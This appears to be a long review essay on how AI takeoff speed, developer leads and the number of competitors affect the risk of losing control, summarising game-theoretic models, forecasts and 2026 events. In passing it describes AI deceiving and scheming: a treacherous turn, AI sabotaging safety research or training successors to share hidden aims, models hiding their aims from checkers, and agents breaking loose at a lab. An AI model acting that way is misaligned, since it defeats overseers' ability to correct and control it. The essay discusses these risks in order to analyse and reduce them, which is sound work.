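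Sytsma then tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. One policy restricted the leader's hardware and slowed its research. Without an intelligence explosion, a medium version of this policy prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of cases and a strong version in 93%, though these figures come from only about 80 simulations. With an intelligence explosion, even the strong version worked in only 12% of cases and otherwise delayed the gap by just over a year. When the follower acted much earlier, the strong version worked in about 25% of cases. A milder policy, which limited the leader's sales to other countries and what it learned from them, prevented fewer than 1% of the 100-fold gaps that involved an explosion.

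This assumes that the follower can restrict the leader's hardware. The United States is currently ahead and also controls much of the supply of advanced chips, so China could not easily use such a policy. American restrictions on Chinese developers would tend to widen the gap.

### What the model leaves out

The results are about economies and don't automatically apply to companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hire from the same pool of researchers, and customers can switch between them within days. The frequent changes of leader suggest that, so far, nothing has reinforced one company's lead strongly enough to outweigh this movement of researchers and customers. The gap between the two countries has been steadier, perhaps because chips and researchers move less freely between them.

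The model also keeps every rate constant. In reality, a follower that was far behind might try harder to copy the leader or join forces with other countries. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, fewer leads would keep widening, and those that did would eventually level off at a very large gap.

Finally, the model assumes that AI can completely replace human workers and always does what its operators intend, so it excludes loss of control. In the model, wider deployment always helps the leader, so a leading country that rushed to deploy unreliable AI throughout its economy would appear to strengthen its lead.

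## Does a slower takeoff lower the risk of losing control?

A developer far ahead of every rival can still lose control of its own AI. Cotton-Barratt and Ord made an early case that a slower takeoff reduces this danger, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They argued that nobody yet knows what form the most powerful AI will take, so much of today's safety research may turn out to be useless. In a slow takeoff, researchers would have time to study systems close to the dangerous ones, which could make their work several times as valuable. They thought concern would also spread through society, as it has over climate change, and could lead to perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before.

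They also expected a slow takeoff to leave several developers with similar AI. They were unsure whether that would be good overall, but it would make the world less vulnerable to a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to seize power.

They advised working towards a slow takeoff but preparing for a fast one. Little safety research would happen in a fast takeoff, so each extra piece would matter more. The two aims can conflict. An AI modelled closely on the brain would probably be hard to understand, which is a reason to avoid building one if takeoff will be fast. But it might also struggle to improve itself, so building it could make takeoff slower.

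### What developers could do with more time

Some safety research has to happen in sequence. Researchers train a model, look for misbehavior, try a remedy and test whether it still works on a stronger model. If each round takes two months, an 18-month takeoff allows nine rounds and a four-month takeoff allows two, no matter how many researchers take part.

AI could do much of the safety research itself. If it speeds up that research as much as it speeds up everything else, a short takeoff might contain as much of it as a long one. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) agrees that automated safety research would help a great deal, because human researchers are scarce and slow, but points out that the AI systems would need time too. Safety research could also speed up less than the research that makes AI more capable, because it is much harder to check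 whether a model is hiding its aims than whether its code runs faster, especially if the model doing the checking may be hiding its own.

More time also makes warnings more useful. When AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, outsiders did not learn how serious the incident was until August. A three-month delay is a small part of a five-year takeoff but most of a four-month one. In the shorter takeoff, the developer could have built something much more dangerous before anyone else understood the first failure.

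Faster research also makes human review less thorough. If AI makes ten times as many changes to a developer's code and training methods while the number of human reviewers stays the same, each reviewer has a tenth of the time for each change. An AI with aims of its own might then sabotage the research, or train the next model to share those aims, without anyone noticing.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests a rule against this. Developers could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. This would delay the point at which AI could sabotage research, and the public would probably see each model before it began work on its successors. The rule would restrict developers most in a fast takeoff, when a nine-month-old model is far weaker than the newest one.

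Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain. By the same modelling, the six-week delay to a training run that Anthropic announced in November would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

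Governments and the public also need time to respond. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning of capabilities accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down. An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes the benefit of a slower takeoff as a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before dealing with the technology of 2200.

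### When delay adds risk

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. State risk comes from being in a dangerous condition and grows the longer that condition lasts. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the example of an asteroid strike, which becomes more likely the longer people go without a defence. Running an AI that might escape also carries state risk. Step risk comes from a transition, such as switching on a much stronger AI for the first time, and does not depend on how long people waited beforehand.

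A slower takeoff spreads the same steps over more months. If nobody learns anything in the meantime, the step risk stays the same and the state risk grows, so total risk rises. A slower takeoff lowers total risk only if safety improves quickly enough to outweigh the added state risk.

Suppose a developer is about to switch on a new AI and has a 20% chance of losing control of it. Each month of safety research reduces this step risk by a tenth of what remains. Meanwhile, the developer's current AI carries a state risk of either 1% or 3% a month.

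| Months of delay | Step risk | Total risk if state risk is 1% a month | Total risk if state risk is 3% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 13% | 17% | 23% |
| 8 | 9% | 16% | 28% |
| 16 | 4% | 18% | 41% |
| 24 | 2% | 23% | 53% |

With the safer current AI, the first month of delay removes two percentage points of step risk and adds about one point of state risk. The best delay is about eight months. After that, so little step risk is left that another month adds more state risk than it removes step risk, and a two-year delay is worse than none. With the more dangerous current AI, even the first month of delay raises the total risk. The example slightly understates the benefit of delay, since safety research would probably make the current AI safer too.

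Waiting also leaves people exposed to dangers unrelated to AI, such as natural disasters and other new technologies. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a later session of Grace's reading group, Bostrom judged in 2014 that these dangers were small compared with the step risk from AI.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) gives much more weight to the harm done by waiting. He considers only the interests of people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day, many from diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach very capable AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. The longest delays make sense when safety research progresses fairly slowly. If it progresses very fast, the danger soon falls and a short wait is enough, and if it progresses very slowly, waiting achieves little.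 This is an argument about when superintelligence would be worth the risk, since hurrying might save lives but would not make an AI any easier to control.

### From 75% to 40%

The AI Futures Project's August article includes a worked example of how much a slowdown might help. In it, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months from automated coding and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A safety-case regime lowers that chance to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. Under this regime, outside assessors with employee-level access estimate how much risk each company is running, and the government sets a limit.

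These figures are judgements that the article offers "for the sake of example", and it describes its authors as highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. They are based on a scenario with three leading companies, each of which has a roughly 1% chance per month of causing a takeover. Over 18 months, that adds up to a 42% chance that at least one of them does. The article compares this with US aviation rules, which allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

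Other forecasters give lower figures for related questions. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. Gan's model of competing companies uses the worked example's numbers as one scenario and also tests a starting risk of 25%. Gan calculates that this risk would fall to 10% if the regime removed the same proportion of the danger.

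The timing of a slowdown may matter as much as its length. The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay near the end of takeoff, when the danger is greatest and stronger AI can help with safety research. Bostrom also expects a burst of progress in safety research in the first weeks or months after developers build the advanced system researchers are worried about, because they can then test it directly.

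In Gan's *Risk Ceilings* model, an early pause works better than a late one, even though three-quarters of the risk at full speed comes in the last three months. A 12-month pause just after AI automates coding, with the freed computing power moved to safety research, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. The AI is still fairly harmless at that stage, and what researchers learn reduces the risk from every later model. A one-month pause that begins in roughly the last six weeks of takeoff raises the risk, because the AI is already dangerous and little of the risk the model counts is left for new knowledge to reduce.

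That result depends on early lessons still applying to much stronger AI. Gan also tries a version in which half of the knowledge is lost during takeoff and safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. The best time to start the pause is then after nine months, which leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% from pausing at once. The model also leaves out any danger after takeoff ends, so it may understate the value of late research.

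None of this independently supports the worked example, because Gan chose the productivity of safety research to make the model reproduce the fall to 40%. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of losing control, so a regulator cannot know how long a pause should be.

Developers could also do more safety research without slowing down. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that takes the computing power for this research from its customers instead of from capability research. Every new capability still arrives on its original date, but a 75% risk of losing control falls to 51%, and a 25% risk falls to 14%.

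The AI Futures Project has since become less hopeful about safety cases. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody currently knows how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, and that assessors under pressure to keep going would probably approve dangerous models anyway. Westover compares the policy to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may work less well than expected.

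The group's members now prefer simpler limits but do not expect them to be enough either. Larsen and Dean estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that capping capability research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They think the cap would most likely not prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to negotiate a more durable agreement. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

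### Can people lose control gradually?

People might also lose control without any AI seizing power. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. As AI replaces that work, institutions have less reason to respond to human interests. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less need to keep its citizens productive and content. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a similar route to catastrophe, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it cannot recover from a shock.

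One reply is that a fast takeoff would not avoid this problem. If developers kept control of a superintelligence, companies and governments would still have reason to replace people with it, and could do so sooner. A gradual takeoff at least leaves time to decide which powers people should keep. But time may not be enough, because there may never be an incident alarming enough to make people act. Each company that hands another decision to AI may be acting sensibly, given what its competitors are doing. Preventing this gradual loss of control would take rules about where institutions may rely on AI, as well as slower research.

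### More people with dangerous AI

In a gradual takeoff, more people would have access to nearly superhuman AI, and for longer. Bostrom warns in his 2026 paper that such systems could help people make biological weapons, run swarms of autonomous drones, disrupt politics or start a major war. All of these raise the state risk. If that risk is high enough, as in the last column of the table, delay does more harm than good.

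Developers can withhold the most dangerous abilities and protect their models better. Moving fast would not limit powerful AI to a few developers if others could steal it. The AI Futures Project points out that, with security as weak as it is now, China might obtain superhuman AI right after American companies built it. Slowing down could even lengthen the American lead at that stage, but only if the companies' security actually improved during the delay.

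### Unused computing power

A pause may also make the later takeoff faster. If factories keep making chips while developers stop training stronger models, the pause creates the kind of compute overhang that Altman hoped to avoid by starting early.

In Gan's models, computing power doubles every six months, so a developer that pauses for a year has four times as much when it resumes. Gan assumes that this doubles the speed of research. If the developer then goes back to working as it did before, takeoff lasts about 11 months instead of 18. The pause delays the end of takeoff by only about five months, and people have less time to respond once takeoff begins.

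The developer could avoid the jump by restarting more slowly. In *Risk Ceilings*, a developer that has paused for a year can follow the original 18-month path with an eighth of its chips instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research or customers. But someone would have to enforce that limit, because a company could move chips from its customers back to capability research as soon as the rule lapsed. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks halting progress and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder. He is more open to pacing, in which development speeds up or slows down according to how well society can cope.

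A longer pause leaves more spare computing power, which the AI Futures Project describes as "dry tinder" that could cause a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed. The group's plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040, *AI 2040*, therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", a deterrent that puts each side's chips at risk.

Improvements in algorithms can also build up during a pause. Carlsmith notes that research on algorithms is harder to monitor than chips, and that each improvement makes any computing power outside the agreement more useful. A long pause would therefore have to limit that research as well, or inspectors would need to find smaller and smaller hidden computing centres each year.

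## Does a longer lead make the leader more careful?

Slowing down for safety gives rivals time to catch up, so a developer's lead limits how long it can slow down and stay ahead. In the earlier example, eight months of safety research cut the chance of losing control of a new AI from 20% to 9%. A developer eight months ahead could do all of that research and still finish first. With a lead of one month, it could cut the chance only to 18% before a rival caught up, and the rival might switch on a similar AI without doing any of the safety research.

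A lead gives a developer the opportunity to be careful. Whether the developer takes that opportunity depends on what it could gain by staying further ahead and on how its rivals respond.

### A race with known capabilities

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this argument into a simple game. Each developer has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The developer with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and the winner's safety level is the chance that the AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.4, there is a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of a disaster that harms everyone.

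A developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity towards that rival. It doesn't mind who wins if its enmity is 0, and it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capabilities. The laggard can win only if it undercuts the leader's safety level by more than the leader's lead. Winning is therefore worth, at best, just under the leader's safety level minus the lead. If the laggard holds back, the leader wins, which is worth the leader's safety level times (1 − enmity). So the laggard has no reason to cut corners if

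leader's safety × (1 − enmity) ≥ leader's safety − lead

which simplifies to

leader's safety ≤ lead ÷ enmity

The leader wants as much safety as possible without tempting the laggard to overtake it, so it sets its safety level to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To win, the laggard would have to choose a safety level just below 0.2, so winning would be worth about 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same amount (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the laggard could win with a safety level just below 0.4. Winning would then be worth about 0.4, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.3. The laggard would lower its safety level to win, and the leader would have to lower its own in response.

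| Lead | Leader's safety if enmity is 0.5 | Leader's safety if enmity is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20% when enmity is 0.5. Halving enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead, and may be easier to arrange. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

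The top row is too pessimistic as a prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level in mid-2026, and both still did safety research. Real developers also have to consider laws, their reputations and worried employees, which the model leaves out. The model is more useful for showing the direction of a lead's effect on caution than for predicting how careful a company will be.

In the model, the lead is a capability gap, and safety precautions use up part of that gap. Measuring the lead this way matters in a fast takeoff, when a three-month lead becomes a larger and larger capability gap. A wide gap helps the leader stay ahead while taking precautions that make its AI weaker or more expensive to run, such as restricting what the AI may do. It doesn't help with a three-month test, because the rival will catch up in three months however wide the gap is.

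### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when developers know less. The table applies their formulas to two developers whose capabilities are drawn at random between zero and a maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners.

| Chance of disaster | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
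|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum capability 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Maximum capability 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the danger is lowest when developers know nothing about either side's capability. A developer in that position can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the winner. It probably wouldn't, so the cut would mostly add risk. When two developers know they are nearly tied, they know a small cut could decide the race, so each keeps cutting safety below the other's level.

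When each developer knows only its own capability, it takes large risks if it is weak. The stronger developer wins, so the winner is reckless only if both are weak. When both capabilities are public, a strong winner will also take risks if its rival is close behind, so full information is more dangerous in the first row. In the second row, both developers are always weak, and learning that they are some distance apart makes the race safer.

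In this game, the developer with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck and varied how decisive a small lead is. With a decisiveness of 1, a developer whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time, and with a decisiveness of 10, 88%. They found that a race is safer when everyone's capability is public than when each side knows only its own, unless decisiveness is high. When luck matters a lot, close rivals gain less by cutting corners, and those who learn that they are far apart benefit more.

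False beliefs about a rival can also drive a race. American scientists built the atomic bomb partly because they feared Germany would build one first. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail. A developer that overestimates its rivals may skip safety work it had time to do.

AI developers fall between these cases, since they publish test scores for the models they release but often keep their best models to themselves. Whether more openness would make them safer depends on what it would reveal. The leader would have reason to slow down if it learned that a rival was a year behind, but reason to hurry if the rival was only a week behind.

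### When a trailing rival gambles

In the 2013 model, the laggard doesn't cut corners as long as the leader keeps its own safety level low enough. A laggard may have more to gain from gambling if it can deploy an AI it doesn't yet understand and win by luck. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), studies this possibility in a race between two states.

In a simplified example, the laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys its best AI now, it has a 30% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise the leader wins. A disaster counts as a loss of 1, and defeat as a loss equal to the enmity between the two developers. The laggard's expected loss is equal to the enmity if it waits and 0.1 + (0.6 × enmity) if it deploys, so it deploys if enmity is above 0.25. If its chance of winning is only 5% and the risk of disaster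 is unchanged, it deploys only if enmity is above about 0.67. If it has no chance of winning, it never deploys, as long as it would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

In the full model, the laggard may also catch up by learning more about the technology, which gives it a safer way to compete. In one of the paper's examples, a state that deploys the most powerful version it knows how to build has an 11% chance of causing a disaster. If it first learns more, so that a version with the same performance is one level below its limit, the chance is 1%.

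A lead can make a race more dangerous. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a fair chance of winning, the laggard gambles while it is behind and becomes more careful once it draws level. The leader may respond by deploying early, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is too weak to win even by gambling, a clear lead is safer than a close race. Stafford and colleagues compare the dangerous case to a runner who is behind but close enough to win by taking a short cut.

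A rival might pass through all of these positions during a takeoff, even if the leader's calendar lead stayed the same. Early in the takeoff, a follower six months behind might be close enough to gamble, but near the end it might be too far behind in capability to compete. If so, the most dangerous time would be while the capability gap was widening.

Safety research can also backfire in this model. With an enmity of 0.3, neither side deploys the most powerful version in the safest outcome if doing so carries a disaster risk above about 20%, but both always deploy it if the risk is below about 17%. A modest safety improvement can therefore lead both sides to deploy a version they would otherwise have held back. A large improvement still helps, because the lower risk more than offsets their greater willingness to deploy. So a leader that spends a short lead on a partial fix and shares the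 result could leave the race no safer.

### A bargain that needs the right gap

The leader might instead give the laggard a reason to stop. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a second preliminary paper, models an agreement in which the laggard gives up its own research and the leader shares some of its discoveries. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it hands over something older, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the agreement, both go back to racing.

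In one worked case, the agreement holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. When the gap is one, the laggard has such a good chance of winning that it would rather race. When the gap is three or more, the leader fears the laggard so little that it would rather keep its discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. When they made losing the race less bad for the loser, the agreement failed at every gap in this case, because the leader no longer feared a race enough to share anything.

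They also describe a "Hopeless Laggard" effect. When everyday advances in AI bring only small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind stops racing, with or without a deal. But if those advances are valuable enough, it keeps racing however far behind it is, because they make the research worth doing even if it never catches up.

Paying the laggard to stop racing may not work as well as sharing discoveries with it. If the leader only paid, the gap would keep growing, and eventually the leader would have no reason to go on paying. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to race again.

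The paper's historical example is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union were willing to offer this deal partly because several countries could have built a bomb within a decade. It may be harder to share some AI capabilities while restricting others, since a model that is good at writing ordinary software can also help build the next model. But the paper is right that a very long lead has a drawback, since the leader may stop needing anyone's cooperation.

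### An experiment with 338 people

These results come from assumptions about how developers would behave. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in this kind of game. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them, each playing a company in a technology race.

In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them a step and a half and earned a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a large prize, but a winner who had made unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60%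 or 90% depending on the group.

In this game, a lead gives a player time to develop safely. A player one step ahead can choose safe development for two rounds before a rival who chooses unsafe development catches up.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before the experiment, and the data supported none of them. People facing a maximum risk of 90% made unsafe choices about as often as people facing 60%. A separate test of how willing people were to take risks did not predict their choices in the race either.

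The finding about leads comes from a later exploratory analysis. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and only after adjusting for each person's first choice in the race. Without that adjustment, the reduction was about 21% and not statistically significant (p = 0.113). For people who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the estimates suggest that a lead made another unsafe choice slightly more likely.

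The rival's behaviour was a better predictor. If two players were level and had both been playing safe, and one then made an unsafe choice, the odds that the other would do the same rose by more than 80%. A leader that cuts corners may therefore lose some of the safety that its lead could have provided, because its rivals copy it.

The experiment is weak evidence about AI companies. Players risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone, and a short online game has no regulators, employees or customers. The results give some support to the idea that people feel less pressure when they are ahead, but they don't show how much difference a lead makes.

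### How much time a lead buys

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025), Ryan Greenblatt sorted plans for avoiding an AI takeover by how much political will each would need. He also stated how much time each of the first three would allow for safety work.

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
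| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading company | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | Very little, with limited computing power |

The long periods in Plans A and B depend on governments. A company acting alone has at most the few months in Plan C. It would probably often have less, because no model released since GPT-4 has kept first place for much longer than three months.

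*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises draft research notes on what a responsible company should do with a lead of one to 12 months. The notes recommend saving most of that lead until AI is just capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research. The company would then stop making its AI more capable and use it to work on safety. It would keep part of the lead in reserve because the AI systems that took over the research would need time to build their successors safely.

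The case for waiting, as in the AI Futures Project's argument for a late slowdown, is that stronger AI can do more of the safety research. It assumes that the risk from the company's earlier models stays fairly low in the meantime. In Gan's model, an earlier pause was better unless many early lessons do not apply to stronger AI. Nobody has measured how well these lessons apply, so both recommendations are uncertain.

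The notes discuss several exceptions. A company with an unusually long lead could pause early and still have enough time for the later pause. A company that might not be able to control stronger AI could also stop early, but the notes favour accepting some of that risk to save time for the later work. Poor security is another reason to slow down early. If rivals progress mainly by stealing the leader's work, they slow down when the leader does, so it loses almost none of its lead.

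A company that waits to use its lead may also lose it first. OpenAI's apparent lead over Anthropic disappeared within seven weeks in 2026. Because the company can't observe its rivals' unreleased models, it can't be sure how long it can pause without losing its lead.

The notes describe an AI takeover as arguably the most likely outcome of the plan even with a responsible leader, because a few months is too little time, and predict that real companies will do worse. Companies will probably keep increasing capability past the point where they should stop. As their staff become too slow to follow the work, they will probably also hand over control without ever deciding to. The notes also discuss a leader stopping entirely, letting others overtake it and giving them its safety methods, but call this "self-immolation" and predict that chief executives would reject it.

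### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment (how well its aims match its developers' intentions) and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" for companies that are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

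*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to alignment and related projects. The company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. But dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later, or slightly more, since Lifland thinks his modelling understates the effect a little. The delay is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff and AI systems can still look for better algorithms in November and December and use them when pretraining begins in January.

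The 14-day wait could matter more. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept to it throughout takeoff, it would postpone a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The delays add up because each new model starts helping with research later. Anthropic has so far adopted the wait only as an experiment.

If Lifland is right, the delay does little to weaken Anthropic's position in the race. It also does little to postpone dangerous AI, so most of its benefit has to come from what the company does with the six weeks. Better security could help a lot, and so might having 100 more people work on alignment. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet tell how much either has helped.

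Some readers doubted that it was a real sacrifice. One asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have used its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim made so publicly.

### Spending a lead or extending it

In the 2013 model, the leader uses its whole lead for safety because a narrow win is worth as much as a wide one. Real companies gain from every extra month of lead, since a better model attracts customers, whose money pays for more chips. They will therefore probably be less careful than the formula predicts for any given lead, unless something else makes them more cautious.

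Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a lead can improve safety. He wants Anthropic to start a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He asks people who join because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. He thinks this works best for the company in front, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A company that believes its lead improves safety has a safety reason to extend it as well as a commercial one.

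Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. For example, he said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. It also limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Both decisions kept a finished model from most customers, but neither required Anthropic to stop research. METR found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that it has so far been more willing to give up sales than to slow its progress.

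Amodei rejects a full stop, partly because he doesn't want an authoritarian state to build powerful AI first. One of StanislavKrym's readers defended this kind of reasoning with rough numbers. Suppose a company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it leads, and a 60% chance if someone else does. Stopping alone would lower the chance to 60%, so it should carry on. But every developer can make the same calculation, casting itself as the safer leader. If they all trust themselves more than their rivals, they all carry on, including those that are wrong about being safer.

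The value of a lead therefore depends on who has it. *Ten people on the inside* considers an "irresponsible leader" and suggests that more careful companies behind it should perhaps concentrate on safety research the leader could adopt. The methods would have to be cheap and easy to use, since a leader that cares little about safety is unlikely to slow down for them.

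## Do more competitors make the race faster and more dangerous?

More competitors in a race to build powerful AI could mean less safety work, because each company has more rivals that might finish first. Several economists modelled this race in 2026. In all their models, companies acting on their own may go faster than they would jointly choose to. The models differ on whether greater danger eventually makes companies slow down, and on whether one company's restraint leads the others to hold back too.

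### Splitting the same resources among more companies

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety work, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays the company's AGI.

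If more companies split the same total money, staff and chips, each puts a larger fraction of its share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

With enough companies, the race becomes so dangerous that building AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, but companies race anyway. A catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win, Dziuda explained in an article by the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026).

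For example, suppose the first AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever builds it. A catastrophe is worth −150 to every company, and a safe success is worth 100 to the winner alone. Winning is worth −25 on average, but letting a rival win is worth −75. Each company would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to build it, each would rather be the one who does.

This could explain why company leaders warn about AI while spending billions on it, and why some ask for regulation. A rule that binds every company reduces the pressure to give up safety to keep pace. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a company can sometimes gain by credibly committing to a slower, safer approach, because its competitors then slow down too.

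Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on safety depends on the number of companies. If there are few enough that AGI is worth building, extra resources can make a catastrophe less likely, since companies have room to work on both capabilities and safety. With more companies than that, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. Limiting chips could therefore increase the danger in an industry with only a few companies. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, though this would also concentrate political power. A cautious public project might also help by encouraging private companies to be more careful.

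### A prize for arriving first

Gan models three companies, each with its own AI and its own growing supply of chips. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable, and keeps that share fixed throughout takeoff. A catastrophe at any one company destroys all three. If no catastrophe happens, every company keeps a basic value, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times that value.

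Arriving early helps a company win the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A one-month head start improves a company's odds of beating a rival by just under 8%. A company that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three are level.

Suppose the three companies consider delaying together by another month. None would lose ground to the others, so the only loss would come from receiving the money later, which would reduce each company's expected payoff by 0.25%. They should wait if the extra safety research would improve their chance of avoiding a catastrophe by more than 0.25%.

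A company that waits alone also becomes less likely to win the prize, so it loses another 2.5%, or 2.75% in total. It makes only its own AI safer, which reduces the overall danger by a third as much as a joint delay would. So it waits only if a month's joint delay would improve the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, such as from 25% to 27%.

In general, a racing company waits only if the benefit of a joint month's delay is at least

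(number of companies × discount rate) + (contest sensitivity × (number of companies − 1) × prize share)

The discount rate is the 0.25% a month that companies lose by waiting. Contest sensitivity is how much a month's head start affects the odds of winning, and the prize share is the fraction of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize. With three companies, a sensitivity of 7.5% a month and a prize share of one half, this gives 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%.

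The table shows the resulting paces. Under the common rule, all three companies use the research share that maximizes their joint payoff.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, but a lottery decides who gets the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
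| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

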